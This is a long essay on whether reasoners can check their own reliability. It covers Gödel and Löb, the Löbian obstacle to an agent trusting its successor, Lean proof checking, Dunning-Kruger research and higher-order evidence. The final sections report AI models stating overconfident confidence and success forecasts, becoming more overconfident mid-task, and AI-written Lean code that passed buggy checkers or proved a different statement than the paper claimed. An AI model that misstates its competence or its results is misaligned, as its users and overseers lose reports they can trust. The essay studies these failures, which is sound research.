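Regnault assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can justify it. Without it, two thermometers could disagree and both be right, so disagreement would not reveal an error. Every test by agreement relies on a similar assumption. Someone who remembers leaving their keys in two places has to assume that the keys were not in both to conclude that one memory is wrong.

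A tester must also start by giving reliability some chance of being true, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Beddor imagines irrational Ira, whose probabilities are perfectly consistent but who begins certain that the moon is made of green cheese. No observation that is logically compatible with this belief can change Ira's mind. Similarly, someone who began certain that their eyes were unreliable would remain certain, however often their eyes passed a test.

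Beddor argues that people who began with equal confidence in every possibility could not learn from experience, because there are as many possible worlds in which past patterns break down as worlds in which they continue. Even after seeing many green emeralds, they would have no reason to expect the next one to be green. Nor would many successful tests of their eyes give them reason to expect the next look to be accurate. A test can therefore replace much, but not all, of a person's initial trust with evidence.

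The tester also needs to know how likely each result would be if the source were unreliable. The engineer knows this because people have seen many faulty displays. Nobody has observed a range of minds with unreliable senses and recorded how often their experiences matched, and doing so would require using the senses. So for perception as a whole, the claim that unreliable senses would probably produce conflicting experiences has to be plausible without observation. It is plausible if unreliable senses would be erratic, but not if a demon controlled them.

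No test by agreement can make a fault less likely relative to R if the fault would produce exactly the same results as a reliable source. Suppose R starts with a probability of 0.5, and the hypothesis that a demon is producing perfectly consistent illusions starts with 0.05. Successful tests can rule out the other hypotheses, but R stays ten times as likely as the demon, so R's probability cannot exceed 10/11, or about 0.91. This limit resembles the one that the minimizing principle sets, but it depends on how probable the undetectable faults are compared with R, so someone who started with 0.1 for R and 0.01 for the demon would have the same limit.

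Finally, the tester has to compare the results and reason about them. A person whose memory changed the first reading to match the second would always find perfect agreement. They could avoid this by writing the readings down, but they would still have to reason about them, as with a truth table. Someone who reasoned badly enough could conclude from any result that their reasoning was good.

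## Can a reasoning system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

The problem of using reasoning to check reasoning has an exact version in formal systems. These systems have explicit axioms and rules, so a computer can check whether a series of steps is a proof.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. (Despite its name, this principle is deductive and does not generalize from examined cases.) PA is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. A sound system must be consistent, so a system that cannot prove its own consistency cannot prove its own soundness.

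### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

PA is about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula and proof a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. The consistency of PA becomes Con(PA), the sentence that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a system cannot prove its own consistency sentence if it meets certain conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out:

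- The system is consistent.
- A mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs.
- Its formula for "provable" behaves as provability should. If the system proves A, it also proves that A is provable. It proves that if A and "if A, then B" are both provable, so is B. And it proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

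The last condition rules out a trick due to J. Barkley Rosser. Suppose a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof with a smaller code number proves the sentence's negation. PA can show that 0 = 1 has no such proof in PA. But it can show the same about many inconsistent systems, namely those whose first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before their first proof of 0 = 1.

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency, because anything follows from a contradiction. A consistent system that meets the other conditions cannot prove its own consistency. If a system that meets those conditions did prove it, the proof would therefore be evidence that the system is inconsistent, whereas the man who vouches for his own honesty gives no evidence either way.

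The theorem gives no reason to doubt PA, since PA cannot prove Con(PA) if it is consistent. We also want more from a reasoner than consistency. Suppose we add to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is in fact consistent, this axiom is false, but the new system is still consistent because PA cannot refute the axiom.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result about systems that meet the same conditions. If such a system proves "if A is provable, then A", it also proves A.

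To see why, suppose the system proves "if A is provable, then A". Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence S that the system proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then A" is provable too, since it is equivalent to S.
2. If S is provable, it is also provable that S is provable. Together with step 1, this makes A provable.
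3. If A is provable, then A. So A holds.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, then A. This is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S.
5. Since the system has proved S, it can prove that S is provable. By step 4, it follows that A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose a system proves its own consistency, meaning it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable. It can then prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because an if-sentence is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

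"If A is provable, then A" expresses trust in the system about a single sentence, A. Suppose a mathematician wonders whether an equation has a whole-number solution. Before looking for a proof, they want to show within Peano arithmetic (PA) that if PA proves there is no solution, then there is none. By Löb's theorem, they can show this only if PA already proves there is no solution, in which case they didn't need the assurance.

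This also bears on Cohen and Wedgwood's argument for trusting colour vision, which supposes that a card looks red and infers that it is red. The formal counterpart would be to suppose that A is provable, infer A, and conclude that if A is provable, then A. A system that allowed this for every sentence would prove every sentence. Inferring A after proving that A is provable is much safer, and adds nothing false if the system is sound. Weatherson's worry about using good inferences inside a supposition is therefore correct for formal proof, but the argument about colours might still work, because a card's looking red is not a proof that it is red.

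### Proving consistency from outside

Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving PA consistent in a different system, and Gerhard Gentzen did so in 1936 using ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω², ω^ω and taller and taller towers of powers. The first ordinal beyond all these towers is ε₀.

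Gentzen assigned each proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀ and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. Gentzen's argument needs the principle that no such sequence exists. PA can prove the principle for each ordinal below ε₀, but not for all of them at once.

On the contribution reading of the minimizing principle, Gentzen's argument can justify belief in PA's consistency only as far as we are justified in accepting his principle about ordinals. Someone who doubts PA may well doubt this principle even more. But the principle is not simply a stronger version of PA, because PA allows induction on any property its language can express, however complicated, while Gentzen needed his principle only for properties that a calculation can check. The proof can therefore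 support belief in PA's consistency for someone who distrusts induction on complicated properties but finds the ordinals clear.

Suppose this person is 0.7 confident that PA is consistent and 0.8 confident in everything Gentzen assumed. Once they understand the proof, these figures are incoherent, because the assumptions imply that PA is consistent. They must become more confident that PA is consistent or less confident in the assumptions, and the proof does not determine which.

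Logicians can also add what PA cannot prove as a new axiom. They often add a reflection principle, which consists of every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A". Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives Con(PA), so the new system can prove that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. One can then add a reflection principle for the new system, and so on. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, describes how logicians continue even after infinitely many steps by combining all the systems so far and starting again. Each system whose axioms are mechanically recognisable still cannot prove its own consistency.

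Someone who accepts PA can still reasonably accept its reflection principle. If they think the axioms are true of the whole numbers and the rules preserve truth, they should think PA is sound. But this confidence comes from their understanding of numbers, and PA's own proofs add nothing to it.

### Artemov's dissent

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks PA can prove its own consistency after all, and that Con(PA) is the wrong way to express it. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he argues that David Hilbert, who called for consistency proofs in the 1920s, wanted to show that no actual derivation ends in a contradiction. Actual derivations are finite and have ordinary numbers as codes. But PA's axioms also hold in non-standard structures, which contain extra "infinite" numbers. Con(PA) is false in some of these structures because an infinite number there counts as the code of a proof of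 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no real proof.

Artemov replaces Con(PA) with an infinite series of sentences: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. His "selector proof" of this series has two parts, a procedure that constructs a PA proof of each sentence and a PA proof that the procedure always works. Given a derivation, the procedure does the following:

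1. It finds a limit on how complex the formulas in the derivation are.
2. It constructs a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit.
3. It proves that the axioms in the derivation are true by this definition and that the rules preserve truth, so every line is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, it concludes that the derivation does not prove 0 = 1.

The procedure has to construct a new definition for more complex derivations because no definition in PA's language covers all of PA's formulas.

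The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck objected in 2019 that inconsistent systems can pass a test much like this one. One can prove that even PA with the added axiom 0 = 1 proves every sentence in the corresponding series. Grobner gives a procedure for finding the proofs. If a number is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation shows this, and if it is, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the number is not such a code. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that this was not his proposal, which also requires an ordinary mathematical argument that derivations never reach a contradiction. He formalises that argument in PA only to check that it uses nothing beyond PA.

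Chow (2019), in *Forward*, considers it tenable to count such a series of proofs as a consistency proof, but says that logicians have long known of this option and that many hesitate to treat infinitely many proofs as one finite proof. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, does not take sides but shows that PA has a selector proof of a system's consistency if and only if PA can prove that its own consistency implies that system's. PA itself meets this condition trivially, though Artemov could answer that a proof obtained this way would not meet his further requirement.

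Artemov's result offers little to someone who doubts PA. It shows in PA that every sentence in the series has a PA proof, but to infer from this that the sentences are true, the doubter would have to trust PA's proofs. The ordinary mathematical argument does not avoid the problem. It uses induction on formulas of unlimited complexity, and the doubter can trust it no more than the parts of PA it uses.

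### Trusting a successor

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of ideal agents, encountered Löb's theorem when they asked how an agent could safely build its own replacement. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the general problem, in which an agent builds a similar or better version of itself, which then does the same. The first agent needs some reason to trust that the later ones will keep to its goals.

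In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only when it can prove in some formal system that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The agent can easily prove that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. To approve the successor, it must also prove that these actions will be safe. This requires proving "if the system proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for actions the agent has not yet examined. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that the system already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to do the successor's work in advance, which would leave little point in building it.

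The agent could instead build a successor that uses a weaker system, whose soundness the agent can prove. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, and after enough generations the systems would be too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They found partial solutions, each with drawbacks.

The obstacle arises only if the agent demands proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and co-authors described logical inductors, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise those probabilities over time. The definition uses an imaginary market in which a sentence's probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. A program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

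They proved that logical inductors come to trust their own later probabilities. Roughly, for any level p,

probability of A now, given that its later probability will be above p ≥ p

with any shortfall shrinking towards zero as the program runs. For example, if the program supposes that it will later be more than 0.9 confident in a sentence, it should now be at least about 0.9 confident in that sentence on this supposition.

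This is compatible with Löb's theorem because the program does not prove that its later opinions will be right. If it works from PA, its probability for Con(PA) never settles at 1. Its self-trust also has some basis, because if it kept setting high prices for sentences that turned out false, a trader could profit by betting against them. But the guarantee concerns only the long run, so a logical inductor may be badly wrong at any particular time.

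### Checking the proof instead of the prover

PA cannot prove in general that if A has a proof, then A. But for any particular series of steps d, it can prove "if d is a proof of A, then A". If d is a proof of A, PA can prove A by the same steps. If d is not a proof of A, PA can establish this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first part is false. An agent can therefore let an untrusted successor search for proofs, as long as the agent checks each proof itself before acting on it.

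Mathematicians use the same method with Lean, a computer language for writing proofs. A relatively small program called the kernel checks every step, whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI system wrote the proof. If the kernel works, the argument does not presuppose that the author is reliable, so doubts about the author do not limit how well justified the theorem is.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

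Checking a proof can take so much computing power that most people have to take someone else's word for the result. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Xena post reports that its author could not compile them until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel may also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel failed to check part of a definition. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. As de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), nanoda performed the check that the kernel missed but had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because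 its programmers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught such an error after a kernel had missed it. De Moura, who created Lean, thinks independent checkers are still useful because the false proof had to exploit two different bugs. Both points are reasonable. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, only one faulty proof in a million will pass both. But this calculation doesn't apply when an author searches for a faulty proof that both will accept.

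Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which AI models wrote and proved consistent under human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. The proof therefore relies on an outside assumption, as Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect, and to some extent on the older kernel. It is still a real test, because trying to prove a faulty checker correct often exposes the fault. De Moura thinks that finishing a similar proof for lean4lean would have revealed the Collatz bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

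Even a perfect checker proves only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one the mathematician meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for example, proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

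An expert can usually compare the two statements by reading them, but some formal statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. Lean's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines, and the Xena author has met nobody who claims to have checked all its definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is Lean's acceptance of a proof, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence against careless mistakes but weaker against a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

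The written proof may also differ from the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is correct, the mismatch does not undermine the theorem, but it means Lean has not checked the argument people are reading. Someone still has to compare the two proofs, using their own eyesight, memory and understanding of mathematics.

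## When can a person's report of their own competence be trusted?

People who compare two proofs usually have some idea of how well they are doing. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of such self-assessments by asking people to judge their own performance and comparing their judgments with their scores.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and their success rate. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they say they are 70% sure. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

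A person can have good calibration or good discrimination without the other. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ann says she is 70% sure of every answer. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so her confidence does not help anyone find her 30 mistakes. Ben says he is 100% sure of each of his right answers and 90% sure of each of his wrong ones. His discrimination is perfect, but his calibration is poor because his average confidence is 97% and all the answers he was 90% sure of are wrong.

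Someone who knew Ben's record could correct for his overconfidence by rejecting every answer he was only 90% sure of, but nobody could tell from Ann's reports which of her answers to reject.

### The unskilled and unaware

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, studied whether people who are bad at something realise it. They gave Cornell University students tests of humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate their percentile rank among other students, where 50 is average. The humour test scored students on how closely their ratings of 30 jokes matched those of professional comedians, while the other tests had definite right answers.

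The table shows the results for the lowest-scoring quarter of the students in each experiment.

| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile | Their estimate of their ability | Their estimate of their test rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked |
| Logic (law school questions) | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 |
| Logic (card puzzles) | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 |

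These students also overestimated how many questions they had got right. On average, the lowest quarter on the card puzzles thought they had solved 5.5 out of 10 but had solved 0.3. The highest-scoring quarter tended to rank themselves too low. In grammar, for example, they put their test performance at the 70th percentile when it was at the 89th.

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that doing a task well often takes the same skill as judging whether it was done well. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and then see nothing wrong when they reread the sentence. Like Roxanne with her fuel gauge, they are checking an answer against the source that produced it.

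If this is right, poor performers should also be bad at judging other people's work. Kruger and Dunning invited back the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters on the grammar test and had them mark tests by five other students. The correlation between the marks they gave and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the low scorers and 0.66 for the high scorers. Seeing the other tests led the high scorers to raise their estimates of their own rank, which made those estimates more accurate, but it did not lead the low scorers to lower theirs.

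In the card-puzzle experiment, half the students then spent ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, and everyone went back over their original answers. In the lowest-scoring quarter, the trained students cut their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The training gave students a better way of judging their answers than the one they had used to produce them. It also taught them to solve the puzzles, so they recognised their incompetence only as they became more competent.

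### The statistical criticism

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that low scorers would overestimate themselves the most even if everyone were equally bad at self-assessment. Part of their explanation is regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so people with very low scores will usually rate themselves higher than they scored. The other part is that most people think they are better than average.

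Suppose everyone ranks themselves at the 66th percentile, whatever their score. The lowest quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will overestimate themselves by about 54 points, while the highest quarter, at about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by only about 22. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression to the mean alone would make the errors at both ends equally large, but their reply fails if people also tend to rate themselves above average.

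*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The lowest-scoring quarter got about 35% right and the highest about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. That pattern looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, but when asked how certain they were of each answer, the low scorers were considerably less certain than the high scorers.

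Regression does not easily explain the training experiment, because the students were reassessing a test they had already taken. The experiment also found that untrained students in the lowest quarter correctly judged whether their answers were right or wrong in only 3.5 cases out of 10. Kruger and Dunning took this as evidence that these students were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the students had almost no right answers and thought they had about six, so they were bound to misjudge about six. Their low score therefore mostly follows from their overestimate and does not explain it.

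### Later tests

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests, with about 3,500 people taking each. They point out that even a perfectly rational person who did badly might overestimate their score. Such a person would combine their impression of how each question went with what they expected beforehand, so if they expected to do fairly well, their estimate would be too high.

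Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of this explanation. In one, everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer is right. In the other, low scorers are more likely to, as Kruger and Dunning claimed. The second version fitted both sets of data better. Its estimated chance of misjudging an answer in logic was 50% for someone with no right answers, no better than guessing, and 35% for someone with a perfect score. For grammar, the chance fell from 45% to 35%.

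This supports Kruger and Dunning, but the difference is modest, and under the model even the best performers were poor judges of their own answers. The researchers also inferred these error rates from people's estimates of their total scores instead of asking about each answer.

Studies that do ask about each answer have had mixed results. McIntosh and colleagues tested 537 British adults on biology and probability and found that those who knew less were less confident. They cite earlier experiments in which poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones but still less confident overall than good performers. This counts against the popular idea that fools are more confident than experts, but it doesn't show that poor performers are well calibrated. Someone who is 65% sure on average and right 45% of the time is less confident than an expert who is 85% sure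 and right 80% of the time, but more overconfident.

*The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026), presented at a conference, reports a study of 383 students who took an English test. The low performers were highly confident in both their right and their wrong answers, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But according to Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, people who know little about politics generally admit it. A paper in *Psychological Review* attributes the classic Dunning-Kruger finding to flawed statistical analysis, according to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*.

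Researchers therefore still disagree about whether low performers are especially overconfident, and the answer may vary with the subject. There is better evidence that low performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This weakness matters more to anyone relying on their reports, because a listener who knows how overconfident someone is can allow for the overconfidence.

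### Losing an ability without noticing

Anosognosia is an extreme case of being unaware of one's own incapacity. Kruger and Dunning describe patients with damage to the right side of the brain who cannot move their left arm and do not know it. When a doctor asks such a patient to pick up a cup with their left hand, the patient fails to do so. The patient may say that they are tired, did not hear the instruction or did not feel like doing it, but never says that the arm is paralysed.

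Kruger and Dunning compare incompetence to this condition, but the two probably work differently. A single gap in someone's knowledge of grammar can both cause a mistake and hide it. But people who cannot move an arm normally notice that it has not moved. A patient whose arm is numb from an anaesthetic, for example, knows they cannot lift it. The brain injury therefore seems to have also damaged a separate ability to detect the paralysis.

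The patient's failure to move the cup is good evidence of paralysis, but the patient explains it away. So for a person to learn of a fault from a test, the test must be able to reveal the fault and the person must be able to interpret the result.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Most people whose judgement is impaired can still understand a warning about it. Philosophers call such a warning higher-order evidence because it concerns how well someone is thinking, not what they are thinking about. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is about a pilot called Aisha.

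Aisha is flying a small plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges, does the calculation and concludes that she does. Her reasoning is correct. Then she notices that she is flying so high that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

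She could repeat the calculation. This would help on the ground, where she might be right 90% of the time. Suppose she began with no idea whether there was enough fuel, and errors in the two calculations are independent. If she concludes twice that there is enough, the probability that she is right is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. But if each calculation has only a 50% chance of being right, the probability is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), still 0.5. Hypoxia might also lead her to make the same mistake twice.

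In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) notes that the warning applies to any reasoning the pilot might do from those gauges, not just her first attempt. He thinks she must assess her reliability without relying on that reasoning, and he calls this requirement Independence. It rules out arguing that the gauges show enough fuel, she concluded there was enough, and so hypoxia has not affected her, because she would be checking her reasoning as Wright checked the town hall clock.

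Independence still allows people to use facts about their own reasoning. Suppose you have added up a few numbers several times, on paper and with a calculator, and got 17 each time. A friend gets 13 and claims to have been just as careful. You can remain confident without assuming that 17 is correct. You know that people who check a simple sum this carefully are nearly always right and that you did check it, whereas your friend might be joking.

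Christensen supports his view by comparing two mathematics tests, both of which include the question "2.5 × (9 − 3) = ?":

- In a multiple-choice test, the examiners have put the right answers at random under the letters A to E. Before reading the question, you should be 20% confident that the answer is C. Once you see that C is 15, you should be almost certain.
- In a test where you write in the answer, you work out that it is 15. You then learn that someone has given you a drug that makes people get such questions wrong 80% of the time while feeling clear-headed. Your confidence in 15 should fall to about 20%.

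In both cases your evidence includes a question whose only correct answer is 15. This easily outweighs the statistics about letters in the first case, but not the statistics about the drug in the second. Christensen thinks this is because the drug gives you a reason not to rely on your own working.

### Matching confidence to expected accuracy

*A Non-Probabilist Principle of Higher-Order Reasoning* (Talbott, 2015) gives a rule for how far to adjust one's confidence. Suppose a person is 99% confident in a conclusion. They should ask how often they would expect to be right when the same kind of thinking makes them 99% confident. If the answer is not close to 99%, they have to change something, usually their confidence in the conclusion.

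For example, David works out an 18% tip in his head, gets $4.59, and is 99% sure of the answer. If he expects such calculations to be right 95% of the time, he should be only 95% sure. But if he also checked the answer with a calculator, and expects answers checked that way to be right 99% of the time, he can remain 99% sure. By the same rule, Aisha should be about 50% confident that she has enough fuel.

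Talbott applies the rule to mathematics too. If ten friends each have a hunch about the trillionth digit of π, and each feels certain of a different digit, one of them must be right. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so by that standard the lucky friend is right to be certain. Under Talbott's rule, each friend should be only 10% confident, which seems much more sensible.

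The rule is harder to apply when a case belongs to several categories. Aisha is a pilot at this altitude, but she may also be an experienced pilot who feels well and has been there for only two minutes, and the pilots who fit each description may have a different error rate. Talbott thinks she should use the narrowest category that she believes makes a difference, but her brain may be short of oxygen when she chooses it. She may still be able to read an altimeter and remember a warning from her training, since that is probably easier than calculating fuel. If the warning covered all her reasoning, it would also cover her reasoning about the warning, and philosophers disagree about what she should believe then.

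### Does sound reasoning keep its force?

One objection is that the oxygen in Aisha's blood does not affect how much fuel is in her tank. If her gauge readings imply that she has enough, they still imply it after she looks at the altimeter, and it seems rational to believe what one's evidence implies. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while accepting that she has probably reasoned badly. Titelbaum argues that a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires, which suggests that Aisha should dismiss the worry about her reasoning.

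Critics also apply Christensen's view to itself. Many able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard, its supporters should be less confident in it. Christensen replies that a rule can be correct even for people who have good reason to doubt it.

Sophie Horowitz has a strong reply to Lasonen-Aarnio. Suppose Aisha finds herself in this situation on many flights and stays confident of her conclusion each time. She could then count every conclusion as a success and infer from her perfect record that hypoxia never affects her. This procedure is the same as Roxanne's and looks just as absurd.

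The objection is right about what the readings imply, and someone on the ground with the same readings could be sure that there was enough fuel. But advice to stay confident if one's reasoning was sound doesn't help Aisha, because a pilot who had miscalculated would also think her reasoning was sound. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, suggests that both sides may be right, because words like "ought" refer to different things in different contexts. But to decide whether to fly on, Aisha needs an answer she can use without knowing whether she is impaired. She would do best to radio her readings to someone on the ground and ask them to do the calculation.

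### When self-reports are informative

People judge themselves better when they soon find out whether they were right. Jansen and colleagues mention weather forecasters as an exception to the rule that people are poorly calibrated. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know the outcome within a day or so, and can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather that followed.

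Much feedback is less useful than this. Kruger and Dunning note that people rarely hear from others that they lack ability. Failure also has many possible causes, so a student who does badly in an exam can blame tiredness or bad luck. And as the grammar experiment showed, people may not learn from seeing better work if they cannot tell that it is better, whereas a forecaster can see that it is raining without any skill at forecasting.

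A listener can also use a person's known past accuracy. If someone has been right 70% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, the listener can treat their "90%" as 70%. This works only if conditions have not changed much, so Aisha's record at sea level is weak evidence of how accurate her calculations are at high altitude. A written record is better than the person's recollection, since people tend to remember their past behaviour selectively. A record cannot make up for a lack of discrimination, as with Ann, whose reports were accurate on average but never showed which answers were wrong.

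Self-reports are more informative when judging a performance takes a different ability from producing it. Kruger and Dunning give the example of basketball coaches, who may understand the game very well but be unable to dunk. Even a bad golfer can see that a shot went far off to the right. People also tend to recognise their limits when they have no idea how to begin, as when someone who speaks no Slovenian has to translate a Slovenian proverb. Self-reports are least reliable in subjects like grammar and logic, where a person can know enough to produce an answer but not enough to see that it is wrong.

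## When can an AI system's report on its own competence be trusted?

AI companies build language models by training a program on huge amounts of text, then training it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model can produce an answer on almost any subject, whether or not it can tell when the answer is wrong.

People rely on a model to state its confidence in an answer, predict whether it will succeed at a task it has not tried, and report on work it has done. For example, a company might ask a model how sure it is about a tax rule, whether it can repair a faulty program, and, when it stops work, whether the program now runs.

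### Confidence in an answer

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that language models can partly predict whether their answers are right. The probabilities that large models gave to multiple-choice answers were close to how often those answers were right. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models' calculations.

Most people cannot see a model's calculations, so they have to ask it how confident it is. Models have become far more capable since 2022, but the reliability of their stated confidence has not kept up. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence in each answer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly.

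An accurate model can get a worse Brier score than random guessing if it is overconfident. The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between this number and the stated confidence, and averages the results, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four answers and always states 25% confidence scores about 0.19. A model that is right 75% of the time but always states 100% confidence scores 0.25, because it is fully confident even in the quarter of its answers that are wrong.

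Small models' reports can be even less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) state nearly the maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Wrong answers are much easier to identify from how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. So the model contains some information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reflect.

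Another way to check a model's reliability is to ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. This detects guessing, but not a false belief the model learned in training, because the model will repeat it every time.

### Forecasts of success

When failure has serious consequences, a forecast made before a task is more useful than confidence in a finished answer, because the user can still decide not to start. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such forecasts in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them, and found that every model was overconfident.

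Most models' forecasts still contained some information. The researchers measured discrimination, the chance that a task the model solved had received a higher forecast than one it failed, and most models scored above the 0.5 expected from random forecasts. More capable models generally had no advantage, except among Anthropic's Claude models, where overconfidence fell as general ability rose and discrimination seemed to improve too.

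In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of paid work in a row. It earned a dollar for solving a programming task, lost a dollar for failing, and could decline. The researchers picked tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. The model learned the result of each task it accepted before receiving the next offer.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat but became much choosier, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its discrimination had not improved. A model with even modest discrimination can make money by declining the tasks it rates lowest. For example, if it accepts the 50 it rates highest out of 100 and solves 30 of them, it earns $10. All the models kept forecasting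 success more than half the time, despite failing half the tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts, so the forecasts were the main problem.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better once they have started work. They asked ten models for a new forecast after every step of 500 longer software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

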